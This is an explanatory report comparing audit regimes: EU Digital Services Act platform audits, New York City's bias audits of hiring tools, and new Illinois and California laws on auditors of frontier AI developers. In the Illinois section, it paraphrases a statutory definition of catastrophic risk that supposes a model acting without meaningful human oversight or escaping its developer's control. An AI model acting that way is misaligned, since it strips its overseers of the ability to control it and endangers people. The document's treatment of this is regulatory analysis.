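Article 41 requires a compliance function that is independent of the staff who run the service. Its head reports directly to the management body, usually the board, and the company cannot remove the head without the board's approval. The board must also review the company's risk policies at least once a year. The compliance function resembles the second line of the three lines model, but its head has extra protection when objecting to a profitable feature.

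The yearly audit under Article 37 covers all of this and many simpler duties, such as answering complaints and labelling advertisements. If the auditor's opinion is anything less than positive, the platform has one month to write an "audit implementation report", in which it must either explain how it will follow the auditor's recommendations or justify its refusal and describe any alternative.

Under Article 42, the platform publishes the risk assessment, the measures, the audit and its reply within three months of receiving the audit. It may remove confidential information from the public versions, but the Commission and the national regulator receive the full text. The Commission can then request more information, open an investigation and fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. A company that has broken its risk duties must also submit an action plan under Article 75, so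 the Commission's findings should affect the next risk assessment.

The public sees the results late. Platforms completed their first assessments in 2023 but didn't publish them until late 2024, together with the first audits. The Commission had refused an earlier request for one social media company's 2023 assessment. The ombudswoman found that this refusal was maladministration, in the case that produced the European Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the European Commission's refusal to give public access* (2025).

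### Who may audit, and what the opinions mean

The platform chooses its auditor and must check the firm's independence and expertise. Article 37, which the compliance company Prighter reproduces in *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, excludes any firm that in the 12 months before the audit sold the platform other services related to the audited matters. The auditor must promise not to sell such services for 12 months after it. The auditor may not audit the same platform under the DSA for more than ten consecutive years, and its fee may not depend on the result.

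*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) contains the detailed audit rules. It broadly defines the "other services" that can disqualify a firm from auditing a platform, including training, software development, subcontracted moderation and even a small compliance test for the platform's internal use. A firm that helped design a moderation system therefore can't audit it the following month. But the firm that audits the company's financial accounts may also do the DSA audit. Such a firm may still worry about losing a large client, even though success fees are banned.

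The auditor reaches one of three conclusions on each duty. "Positive" means the auditor has high, but not absolute, confidence that the platform complied. "Positive with comments" means the platform complied, but the auditor recommends improvements or has remarks on the benchmarks the platform uses. "Negative" means the platform did not comply. An auditor who cannot reach any of these conclusions with enough confidence has to explain why.

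A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. If an audit covers 50 duties and a platform has an independent 6% chance of failing each one, its chance of failing at least one is 1 − 0.94⁵⁰, or about 95%. The overall opinion is therefore a poor way to compare platforms, because a few late notifications can have the same effect on it as a worthless risk assessment.

### The audit rounds of 2024 to 2026

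EY, Deloitte and KPMG, three of the "Big Four" accounting firms, carried out 17 of the 19 audits in the first round (Albert, *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, 2025). EY audited Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, Pinterest and Snapchat (DSA Observatory, *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, 2025). X, formerly Twitter, hired FTI Consulting.

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) is the fullest comparison of the first two rounds. KPMG sells these audits, so it has an interest in showing that they work, but it took its figures from published reports. In 2024, 84% of the overall opinions were negative. In 2025, 19 of 23 (83%) were negative, and only one, for the pornography site Stripchat, was fully positive.

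For individual duties, the share of negative conclusions fell from 11% to 6%, and the share of positive ones rose from 72% to 79%. Together with the "positive with comments" conclusions, these shares add up to 100%, so they seem to exclude every duty on which an auditor reached no conclusion. Many of those duties were under investigation by the Commission, so excluding them makes the results look better than they are.

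The improvement was also uneven:

| Duty | Negative in 2024 | Negative in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Telling people who report content what the platform decided and how to challenge it (Article 16(5)) | 15% | 43% |
| Processing those reports properly (Article 16(6)) | 36% | 14% |
| Giving users reasons for restricting their content (Article 17(1)) | 26% | 5% |
| Giving priority to reports from officially recognised "trusted flaggers" (Article 22(1)) | 0% | 23% |
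| Publishing complete moderation figures (Article 15(1)) | 31% | 22% |
| Offering a recommender that doesn't use profiling (Article 38) | 22% | 0% |

Each round covered only about 20 platforms, so one platform changes a figure by about five percentage points, and four platforms were new in 2025. Still, the rise for Article 16(5) is too large to come from just one or two new platforms.

Most platforms now offer a feed that does not depend on profiling, and more explain the main factors in their rankings, though often without saying how much each factor counts. Several stopped showing minors any advertisements, which is simpler than proving that none of the advertisements rely on profiling. KPMG found limited evidence that the corrections to content moderation would last.

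The auditors were less satisfied with risk management. Only 30% of the 2025 conclusions on Article 35 were positive without comments, and in 17% of cases the auditor reached no conclusion. In many of the comments, the auditors asked for better documentation.

Some of the 2026 reports were still unpublished at the start of December. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) found that, in the available reports, most companies now compare their protection of children with guidelines that the Commission issued in July 2025. Snapchat added the recruitment of children into crime to its list of risks, and Google added unhealthy relationships with chatbots. According to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, the 2026 audits of companies that signed a code of conduct on disinformation should also cover that code.

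### How X answered its auditor

In the first round of audits, FTI was the only auditor to reach negative conclusions on the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks. Albert reports that FTI found basic gaps in X's analysis of how its recommender system, moderation, advertising and use of data affected those risks. X said it had assessed the data risks separately, but it never gave FTI that assessment.

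FTI also criticised X's analysis of its "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy, under which the company leaves more borderline posts online but shows them to fewer people. X treated the policy only as a way to reduce harm. FTI thought it could also cause harm, because the posts stay up, and expected X to assess both effects.

X refused to carry out the recommendations, arguing in its implementation report that the law was unclear, that the Commission was already investigating the same duties, and that the Commission might disagree with FTI. The last point is a fair reason to be cautious about an expensive redesign, but X could still have written the missing analysis and revised it later.

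For the second round, X replaced FTI with BDO, another accounting firm. BDO belongs to the European Contact Group, an association of large audit firms that advises its members that in many cases they should not give a conclusion on a duty the Commission is investigating. BDO followed this advice. Every conclusion it reached was positive or positive with comments, although its overall opinion was negative because of the number of open investigations. Its report did not include the faults that FTI had found.

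The law did not stop X from doing this. It limits how long a platform may keep an auditor but lets the platform switch sooner, and it allows a platform to refuse recommendations if it gives reasons. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for breaching transparency duties, but it had not yet ruled on the risk duties that FTI had examined.

The association argues for withholding conclusions because the Commission may have evidence the auditor has not seen. Albert suspects that auditors also fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them, and reports that the legal commentator Daniel Holznagel doubts whether the practice has a sound legal basis. The association's argument has some force when the question is whether a measure works well enough, but almost none when a platform cannot produce a document it claims to have written.

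### AliExpress and Temu: what the Commission found

In the first round of audits, KPMG gave no opinion on whether the Chinese marketplace AliExpress had met its risk duties, because the Commission had been investigating the company since March 2024. KPMG did recommend a clearer internal policy on when a new feature needs an extra risk assessment.

The Commission's conclusions were far more serious. In July 2026 it fined AliExpress €550 million, the largest DSA fine so far, for failing to properly assess and reduce the risk of illegal, unsafe and counterfeit products. AliExpress had not realistically assessed whether it had enough staff to review suspicious products (Cyprus Mail, 2026). Its scheme for keeping out counterfeits was also understaffed, and sellers could get around it, according to Retail Insight Network. AliExpress called the fine disproportionate and said it did not reflect the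 company's improvements (Corder, 2026, *EU hits AliExpress with a record 550 million-euro fine*).

KPMG could have investigated the staffing problem, because the audit rules give auditors access to a platform's staff, data and systems. It could have compared the number of suspicious listings with the number that the moderators could review. A negative conclusion in 2024 would have publicly warned AliExpress well before the Commission's preliminary findings of June 2025. The practice of withholding a conclusion during an investigation is more at fault than KPMG's evidence.

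The Commission can also gather evidence without an audit, as it did with Temu, another Chinese marketplace. Temu had not published an audit report by early December 2025, though its first was probably not yet overdue. The Commission studied Temu's risk assessments and data from customs and product-safety authorities, The Paypers reported. It also used a "mystery shopping" exercise, in which an independent organisation bought products from the site and tested them. A high percentage of the chargers tested failed basic safety tests, according to Brussels Signal (2026).

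In May 2026 the Commission fined Temu €200 million because its risk assessment underestimated these dangers. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, Temu had also failed to adequately assess how its recommender system and influencer promotions could spread illegal products. In October the Commission accepted an action plan in which Temu promised to examine its recommender system and use reliable measures of risk. Under the plan, Temu has four months to produce an interim assessment, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026).

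In November the Commission preliminarily found that Temu had also failed to take effective measures against illegal products, a failure that a better assessment would not correct. An auditor could have judged from Temu's files alone whether the assessment was complete, but checking whether it was accurate required buying the chargers.

### The platform's own benchmarks

Critics object that platforms help to write the tests they must pass. Before the audit begins, a platform gives the auditor the benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance, and the auditor bases the audit criteria on them. For example, a platform might decide that removing 80% of known under-age accounts within a month protects children adequately. If it meets that target but the auditor considers it too low, the Commission's rules suggest an opinion of "positive with comments" rather than "negative".

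There are two reasons to start with the platform's benchmarks: the law requires "reasonable" and "effective" measures without specifying how much harm is acceptable, and a benchmark that suits a video site may be useless for a marketplace. The platform is not allowed to influence the auditor's methods, and the auditor can criticise the benchmarks in public, but this criticism puts little pressure on a company if the audit's conclusion is still positive.

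Benchmarks set outside the company work better, and the 2025 guidelines on children provide some. The guidelines are not binding, but KPMG expects them to become the main benchmark for protecting minors. Auditors can already reject a platform's reasoning on this subject. Pornhub argues that checking every visitor's age would drive people to less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. Its auditor, FTI, disagreed, and in 2026 found the site non-compliant on the protection of minors for the second year in a row. Pornhub again refused to introduce the checks, so even with a clear standard and a firm auditor, a regulator was still needed to enforce the result.

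### Accountants as judges of social harm

Another objection is that accounting firms know little about social harm. According to the DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits*, most of the auditors' experience is in financial and sustainability reporting. *DSA Audits* compared audits of eight platforms on a duty to let users label paid promotions. All eight passed, though the auditors appeared to interpret the duty differently and tested it with varying rigour.

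Accounting firms are experienced in checking large numbers of records, which suits many DSA duties. To find out whether a platform sends its notifications on time, an auditor mostly needs to work patiently through a good sample. Judging a recommender's effect on teenagers takes other skills, and the Commission's rules allow a platform to hire several organisations, or its auditor to subcontract work to specialists. A platform could have accountants check its notifications, and psychologists and computer scientists examine its recommender. But the rules do not require this division, and a platform has little reason to look for a more demanding auditor.

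### Process and effect

Albert found that in the first round, auditors mostly checked whether a platform had a documented process and had linked each risk to a measure. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026), a study of the first audits of Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, found inconsistent approaches and no advanced methods for testing algorithms. But under the Commission's rules, auditors must also assess whether the measures are effective, partly by comparing how the platform dealt with each risk before and after introducing them.

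Checking the process first is defensible, because nobody can compare results over time without the platform's records. But better paperwork doesn't necessarily lead to better analysis. In EPD's *The Digital Services Act*, the campaign groups EPD and Civil Liberties Union for Europe compared the first two sets of risk reports. They found no meaningful progress in how platforms dealt with threats to elections and public debate, even though audit results had improved over the same period.

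*Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) suggests a more direct approach, which is to build an audit around specific risk scenarios. For the dieting videos, an auditor could create test accounts that behave like teenagers, let each watch one such video, and count how many more the recommender offers over the next week. Running the same test with and without the platform's new limit would show how much difference the limit makes.

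*Doing Audits Right?* (2025) examines how auditors could sample content and analyse whether it is legal. If lawyers reviewed a random sample of 1,000 posts that moderators had left online and judged 30 of them illegal, the estimated error rate would be 3%, plus or minus about one percentage point. An auditor could repeat this every year to see whether moderation was improving, without relying on the platform's documents.

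The Commission is reviewing the whole DSA and must finish by November 2027. On 4 December 2026, it gave the public six weeks to submit evidence, including on the role of outside groups in enforcement (Scott, 2026, *EU’s Six-Week DSA Review Risks Becoming a Box-Ticking Exercise*). The Commission could fix two of the problems with audits sooner, because it wrote the detailed audit rules and can change them without amending the DSA. It could state that an open investigation does not by itself justify withholding a conclusion, and tell auditors to reach a negative conclusion when a platform meets a benchmark that is too low.

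## New York City's bias audits of hiring tools

Under New York City's Local Law 144, an employer that uses certain software to choose among job applicants must have an outside auditor measure how people of different sexes and races fare, and must publish a summary. The employer doesn't have to correct anything the auditor finds, whereas the DSA combines its yearly audit with a duty on platforms to reduce the risks they find. Nobody certifies the hiring tool. The city passed the law in late 2021, and it took effect on 5 July 2023. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the first law to create a system of third-party audits for AI.

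### Which tools, and who audits them

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law and wrote the detailed rules. Under DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), the law covers software that uses machine learning or similar methods to produce a simple output about an applicant, such as a score or a ranking. The law applies only if the employer relies on that output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a recruiter's. A tool that only transcribes interviews is exempt.

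The same product can therefore need an audit at one company but not at another. If two firms buy the same résumé scorer, the one that gives the score more weight than anything else needs an audit, while the one that gives slightly more weight to an interview doesn't. Each firm decides for itself which case applies. Groves and colleagues point out that the law also exempts a scoring formula whose weights a person sets by hand, even if the person chose those weights in order to discriminate.

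The employer or employment agency that uses the tool is responsible for having it audited, and must stop using it if the last audit is more than a year old. The auditor must never have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool. During the audit, the auditor may not work for the employer or the software vendor, or hold a financial interest in either. Auditors need no licence or accreditation.

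Before using the tool, the employer must post the audit's date, data source and results for each group on the jobs section of its website. At least ten business days before using the tool, it must also notify applicants who live in the city and explain how to request another selection process, though it doesn't have to offer one. DCWP does not approve audits and keeps no public register of them. Penalties range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

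### The impact ratio

For a tool that selects or rejects people, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants who move forward. The auditor then compares the groups:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

In an example from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), a tool selects 412 of 797 white applicants (51.7%) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (43.6%). A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. White applicants have the highest rate here, so the ratio for Black applicants is 43.6 ÷ 51.7, or 0.84. The auditor also calculates ratios for each sex and for each combination of sex and race.

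Employers compare these figures with 0.8 because of the "four-fifths rule". The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal laws against job discrimination, generally regards a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages one group whether or not anyone intended it. In DCWP's example, the ratio would have dropped below 0.8 if the tool had selected 161 Black applicants instead of 170. The EEOC calls the four-fifths rule a rule of thumb, and a ratio above or below 0.8 does not settle whether an employer has discriminated.

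A single selection can change a small group's ratio a lot. In the same example, the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, which gives a ratio of 0.79, but selecting one more would raise it to 0.90. The rules let auditors leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This avoids misleading numbers, but the smallest groups often get no ratio.

Many tools score people instead of selecting them. For these tools, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants, which can hide a large disparity among the top scorers. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and 250 of each score above the median. The official ratio is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the top 100 and 80 of them are men, then 16% of men and 4% of women get an interview, and the ratio of interview rates is 0.25.

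A low impact ratio does not by itself breach Local Law 144. In DCWP's second example of an audit, a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit" has a ratio of 0.33 for Asian women. An employer could publish that figure and keep using the tool. But other discrimination laws still apply, and a rejected applicant's lawyer could use the figure in court, which gives an employer with a bad result a good reason not to publish it.

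### The search of 391 employers

For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) drew a random sample of 391 employers, mostly from companies that had hired Cornell University graduates. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell students looked for audits and notices as if they were applying for jobs, spending up to 30 minutes per employer searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask about anything the students had missed.

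They found audits from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%). Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

Wright and colleagues do not conclude that the other employers broke the law. An employer without a posted audit might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool is exempt, might still be looking for an auditor, or might be hiding a bad result. Outsiders cannot tell which, a situation the researchers call "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

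The study also has limits. Employers that recruit at Cornell mostly offer professional jobs, and because the students did not submit applications, they could not see notices sent only to applicants. But Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) report similar results from a much longer search in *Auditing the Audits*. They spent hundreds of hours looking for audits published up to November 2024 and found audits from 31 organisations, including about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue.

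The published audits may also be unusually favourable. Only 9 of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. But in related interviews by Groves and colleagues, auditors said that many, and perhaps most, tools on the market would fail the four-fifths test. Several said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. The unpublished audits remain unseen, so this isn't proof, but the incentive to withhold unfavourable results is clear. At $1,500 a day, a single continuing violation costs at most $547,500 a year, and Wright and colleagues note that a discrimination lawsuit can cost much more.

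### What the published audits leave out

Gerchick and colleagues analysed 116 audits and found that 53% had at least one ratio below 0.8. All the low ratios were for racial groups or combinations of race and sex. The 53% can't be compared directly with the other study's 9 low ratios in 386, because it is a share of audits, not of ratios. A full audit has 23 ratios (two for sex, seven for race and 14 for the combinations), so a small share of low ratios can be spread across many audits.

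The reported ratios are also less certain than they look, because applicants often don't state their race or sex. In 83% of the audits, this information was missing for some applicants. To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues assumed that everyone with missing information belonged to one group, and calculated that group's ratio if the tool had selected all or none of them. DCWP's first example has 250 applicants with missing information. If all of them were Black, the selection rate for Black applicants could range from 170 of 640 to 420 of 640, and the ratio of 0.84 could range from 0.51 to 1.27. Under this extreme assumption, 70% of the ratios the researchers tested could be below 0.8. Under a milder assumption, that applicants with missing information resemble the others, the share is 28%.

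The rules also allow an auditor to pool data from many employers and jobs. Suppose a tool selects 60 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women for warehouse jobs, and 30 of 100 men and 60 of 100 women for office jobs. The ratio is 0.5 for each job. Across both jobs, the tool selects 90 of 200 men and 90 of 200 women, so the pooled ratio is 1. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) criticises the city's guidance for this reason and recommends measuring adverse impact for each position.

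An auditor may use test data if there are too few real applicants for a statistically significant audit. Gerchick and colleagues found that some auditors used scores from a random number generator as test data, so their audits did not measure how the tool treats real people.

### Between the employer and the vendor

Most employers lease their hiring software from a vendor, which trains the model and maintains it. Local Law 144 imposes no duty on the vendor. The city has authority over local employers but not over software companies based elsewhere, and US employment law focuses on whoever makes the hiring decision. The employer must therefore produce an audit of a system it did not build and often can't inspect.

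Groves and colleagues interviewed 17 practitioners and experts between July 2023 and January 2024 and found that auditors had great difficulty getting data from both employers and vendors. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) observe that the city left auditors, or some future standards body, to decide how to get access to the algorithm and what evidence to collect.

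The vendor often supplies the audit. DCWP gives the example of an employer that asks its vendor for one, and the vendor then sends an auditor data from several customers. This is cheaper than having every customer commission its own audit. But an employer that has already used the tool may rely on such an audit only if it contributed its own data, and readers of the summary usually can't tell how much of the data came from that employer. If the impact ratio is poor, the employer can't retrain the model, and this law doesn't require the vendor to.

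Courts may yet put more responsibility on vendors. According to *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026), a case against the software company Workday is testing whether vendors can face discrimination claims themselves. A second case, against Eightfold AI, concerns whether consumer-reporting law applies to the scores vendors give applicants.

### The Comptroller's audit and a new commissioner

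In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public agencies, published a review of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller found the enforcement "ineffective", according to a law firm's summary, DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCWP relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the test calls about hiring tools that state auditors made to the city's 311 hotline never reached DCWP. One caller was told to complain to the employer.

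DCWP had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The state auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that these concerned matters such as the auditors' independence, the data and the public posting. They write for DCI Consulting, which sells these bias audits and gains from stricter enforcement. The 32 companies came from researchers' lists of employers with published audits, so DCWP's review did not cover employers that had published none.

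DCWP accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It promised to handle complaints better, monitor the yearly deadline and ask the city's technology office for expert help. It declined to set up a process for finding violators without a complaint, to study why it received so few complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the state auditors found. DCWP said that it had limited resources and that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. The lack of evidence is a weak reason, because an agency that waits for complaints is unlikely to find such evidence when applicants can't complain about tools that employers never told them about.

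*Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, reports that the mayor has since expanded DCWP's budget, staff and technical capacity. DCWP also has a more aggressive commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to head consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. His priorities in his first ten months have included algorithmic decisions. DCWP's refusal to look for violators predates him, and he could reverse it. He can also issue subpoenas, which might show whether an employer that has published nothing uses a covered tool.

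Federal policy may be moving away from enforcement against adverse impact. Mills reports that a federal memo of June 2026 argued that such enforcement conflicts with Title VII, the main federal law on job discrimination. If federal agencies stop bringing these cases, employers will have less to fear from publishing a low impact ratio and less reason to improve it.

### Was a first market worth creating?

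Despite their criticism, Wright and colleagues credit the law with some first steps. It created work for algorithm auditors and made public some information that employers would otherwise have kept private. They think its most likely benefit is that employers have to measure what their tools do and discuss whether they need them. Some employers have stopped using the tools in New York even without enforcement, as Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* also found. Dropping the tools doesn't necessarily help applicants, because human recruiters can be biased too, and the law doesn't require employers to publish their recruiters' impact ratios.

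The data are a better argument for the law than the market for auditors is. Gerchick and colleagues counted 11 auditors, but employers, like platforms under the DSA, have little reason to choose a demanding one. Groves and colleagues found wide disagreement about who counts as a legitimate auditor.

The public data have been useful, mainly to researchers and lawmakers. Without them, nobody outside the industry would know about the random test scores or the missing information on race. They are of little use to applicants, since Wright and colleagues found that none of the reports explained enough to help someone decide whether to apply. The data also don't show whether discrimination in hiring has fallen.

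Gerchick and colleagues want employers to file every audit with the enforcing agency, which would publish them in one place and keep old versions. Wright and colleagues would also apply the law to any tool that produces a score or ranking, regardless of how the employer says it uses the result, and suggest a minimum impact ratio. A minimum would have little effect as long as auditors can pool data across jobs, because the warehouse and office jobs above, each with a ratio of 0.5, would pass with a perfect ratio of 1 when combined.

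## Illinois and California: laws on outside auditors of AI

New York City required employers to hire bias auditors but set no standard for the auditors' competence. In 2026, Illinois and California took different approaches to auditing AI developers. Illinois requires the largest developers to hire an outside auditor every year but leaves them to judge which auditors are good. California will vet auditors, though developers don't have to use them.

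Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois bill, SB 315, on 6 July. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, count it as the third state law on large AI developers, after California's and New York's, and note that it goes further than both by requiring a yearly independent audit. New York requires only one audit, when a developer first becomes large enough for the state's law to apply, according to Capitol News Illinois (2026). California's two laws on auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405, followed on 9 September.

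### Who needs an audit in Illinois, and from when

The audit duty in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The Act does not cover a firm that sells only credit-scoring models.

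The Act mainly concerns catastrophic risk, a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The model might give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight, or escape the control of its developer or user. Unfair treatment of borrowers or job applicants doesn't count as catastrophic risk, however many people it affects.

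The Act has two start dates, which is why accounts of when it starts differ. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. From then on, large developers must file a yearly disclosure statement with the state's emergency management agency, publish a report with each new model and report serious incidents, normally within 72 hours. The audits start on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, if that is later. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that amendments moved the deadline from 2027 to 2028, which is true only of the audits.

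The Act sets no deadline for finishing the first audit, so the public may not see a report until well into 2028 or later.

### What the auditor checks

From the same day in 2028, each large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" and follow it. The framework describes how the company decides whether a model is dangerous, how it responds, how it protects the model from theft, and how it manages the risks of using the model internally. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with this and the other duties in the same section of the Act, such as reporting on new models and not making misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The required audit does not cover incident reporting or whistleblower protection, because they are in other sections.

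Because developers write their own frameworks, an audit can confirm that a company followed a bad rule. Suppose a framework requires extra safeguards once a model solves 80% of a set of hacking tasks. A new model solves 75%, and the company releases it without the extra safeguards. The auditor can establish that the company ran the test properly and applied its threshold. Even if the auditor thinks the threshold should have been 50%, the Act doesn't require the auditor to say so in the report. Auditors under the EU's Digital Services Act also start from a platform's own benchmarks, but they must assess whether the platform's measures work as well.

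The auditor must assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have real authority. This assessment may be the most useful part of the report. An auditor could find, for example, that a product manager had overruled the head of safety three times in a year and that nobody had recorded why. JPMorgan's model reviewers had a similar weakness, and checking the bank's written policy would not have exposed it.

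Auditors may see all materials "reasonably necessary" for their work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may restrict copying and note-taking, or require auditors to read documents on its premises. These limits are understandable when a leak could help a rival or a hostile state, but they make it harder to prove later what the auditors saw. The Act doesn't specifically mention access to the model itself or interviews with staff, so auditors and developers could disagree about whether these are reasonably necessary.

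Anthropic, which will be among the companies audited, has proposed a more demanding review. Its June 2026 policy framework, quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), would give evaluators access to a developer's most capable models and have them publish their view of the developer's risk report, including any disagreement with the report's overall estimate of the danger. The Illinois auditor mainly reports whether the developer kept its promises, while these evaluators would also judge whether the system is as safe as the developer claims.

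### Choosing, paying and publishing

When the Illinois bill was in committee, state senator John Curran complained that he saw nothing to stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor. CNHI reports that amendments then clarified who could conduct audits, after requests or recommendations from the state's emergency agency, Senate Republicans, the advocacy group Secure AI and Anthropic. TechNet, a trade association for technology companies, still objected that private auditors would make very subjective judgements without national standards or certification.

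The final text probably excludes an unqualified person, such as a neighbour, from serving as auditor. An auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety, and must follow generally accepted auditing standards. But nobody checks in advance that an auditor meets these requirements. The developer picks the auditor, and the state keeps no list of approved auditors.

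In Illinois, the developer may pay the auditor, but the fee cannot depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The law does not limit how many years an auditor can keep the same client. It also does not expressly ban the auditor from selling that client advice, and it is unclear whether a consulting contract counts as a "financial interest". The EU's rules for online platforms address both the length of the relationship and the sale of advice. Illinois could also have had a public body assign auditors, so that developers could not choose their own.

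Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the emergency agency and the attorney general. The developer may redact what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe the kind of material removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. Even on request, officials are entitled only to a redacted version, which is a serious weakness. Under the Digital Services Act, the regulator gets the full text even when the public doesn't, and a state agency could surely keep the report confidential as well as a private auditor can.

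Only the attorney general can sue. A developer can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one if it skips an audit, fails to publish what the Act requires, makes a misleading statement or doesn't follow its framework. For a company just at the $500 million revenue threshold, a first penalty is at most 0.2% of yearly revenue, and for the largest developers it is trivial. An unfavourable audit is not itself a violation, but the attorney general could use its findings to show that the developer broke its own framework. The Act sets no penalty for an auditor who signs a careless report.

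### How California will qualify auditors

California's SB 813 creates the status of "independent verification organisation" (IVO) for auditors with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI. The status is closer to accreditation than to certification. The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set rules by 1 January 2028 for how auditors apply, what criteria they must meet and how they can lose the status. The first designations may come later.

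Applicants must show their qualifications and describe the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. The agency will consider whether they can assess the risks of AI systems, employ people with enough technical skill and manage conflicts of interest. An IVO can charge the company it assesses a reasonable market rate, but, as in Illinois, the payment cannot depend on the result. The IVO must reach its conclusions free of the company's control and must not depend on the company for its operations or management.

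The agency's procedures for suspending or ending a designation must take account of departures from appropriate standards, false statements in applications or audit reports, conflicts of interest, poor records, cybersecurity lapses, and conduct that casts reasonable doubt on the auditor's integrity or competence. Each IVO also reports every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods, changes in its governance or funding that bear on its independence, and changes to its application information. The report doesn't have to include audit results, so officials could find it hard to tell a strict IVO from a lenient one.

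The second law, AB 1405, applies to a wider group of auditors. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the same agency must open a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or carry out a covered audit without registering. GovBuddy's text of the companion law defines a covered audit as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems an AI system needs to comply with state law. Registered auditors pay a yearly fee, show their registration number in advertisements and give each client a signed statement that they followed the law. The public can report misconduct, and the agency can investigate, remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general.

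Licensed accountants are exempt from some of the reporting and independence rules if they meet certain conditions, and their own professional board investigates complaints against them. This avoids regulating accountants twice, but two bodies will then judge the same kind of work, and they may not be equally strict.

AB 1405's independence rules were weakened as the bill went through the legislature. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final version, according to the digest reproduced by CalMatters, bars auditors from seeking or accepting a job with the client while taking part in the audit, and from having an interest or relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. An auditor could therefore finish a favourable report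 and immediately start negotiating for a job at the company, unless the agency's own rules prohibit it.

Neither designation nor registration requires a developer to do anything. SB 813 includes an explicit provision that nobody needs an IVO or a covered audit to develop or use AI in California. A developer that hires an IVO gets some public trust and possibly some help in court. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A developer could offer the audit as evidence that it took care. The injured person could reply that the auditor examined an older version of the model, or point to a warning in the report that the developer ignored.

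### What SB 813 lost on the way

The first version of SB 813 was far more ambitious and would have let private bodies, then called multistakeholder regulatory organisations, write standards, audit AI models against them, certify the models and withdraw the certificates. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, the certificate would have been a complete defence against a claim, except for intentional misconduct.

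| Version | Who approves the private bodies | What the bodies do | Effect in an injury case |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Attorney general | Set standards, audit and certify | A certificate defeats the claim, unless the harm was intentional |
| May 2025 | Attorney general | The same | The court presumes that the developer took reasonable care until evidence shows otherwise |
| January 2026 | A new state commission | Carry out the risk plans they submitted when applying | No presumption |
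| July 2026 | A state agency, using the commission's criteria | Assess whether AI goes well beyond the legal minimum | An audit is relevant but not conclusive |
| September 2026 (signed) | Government Operations Agency | Assess risks, with methods they propose | An audit is relevant but not conclusive |

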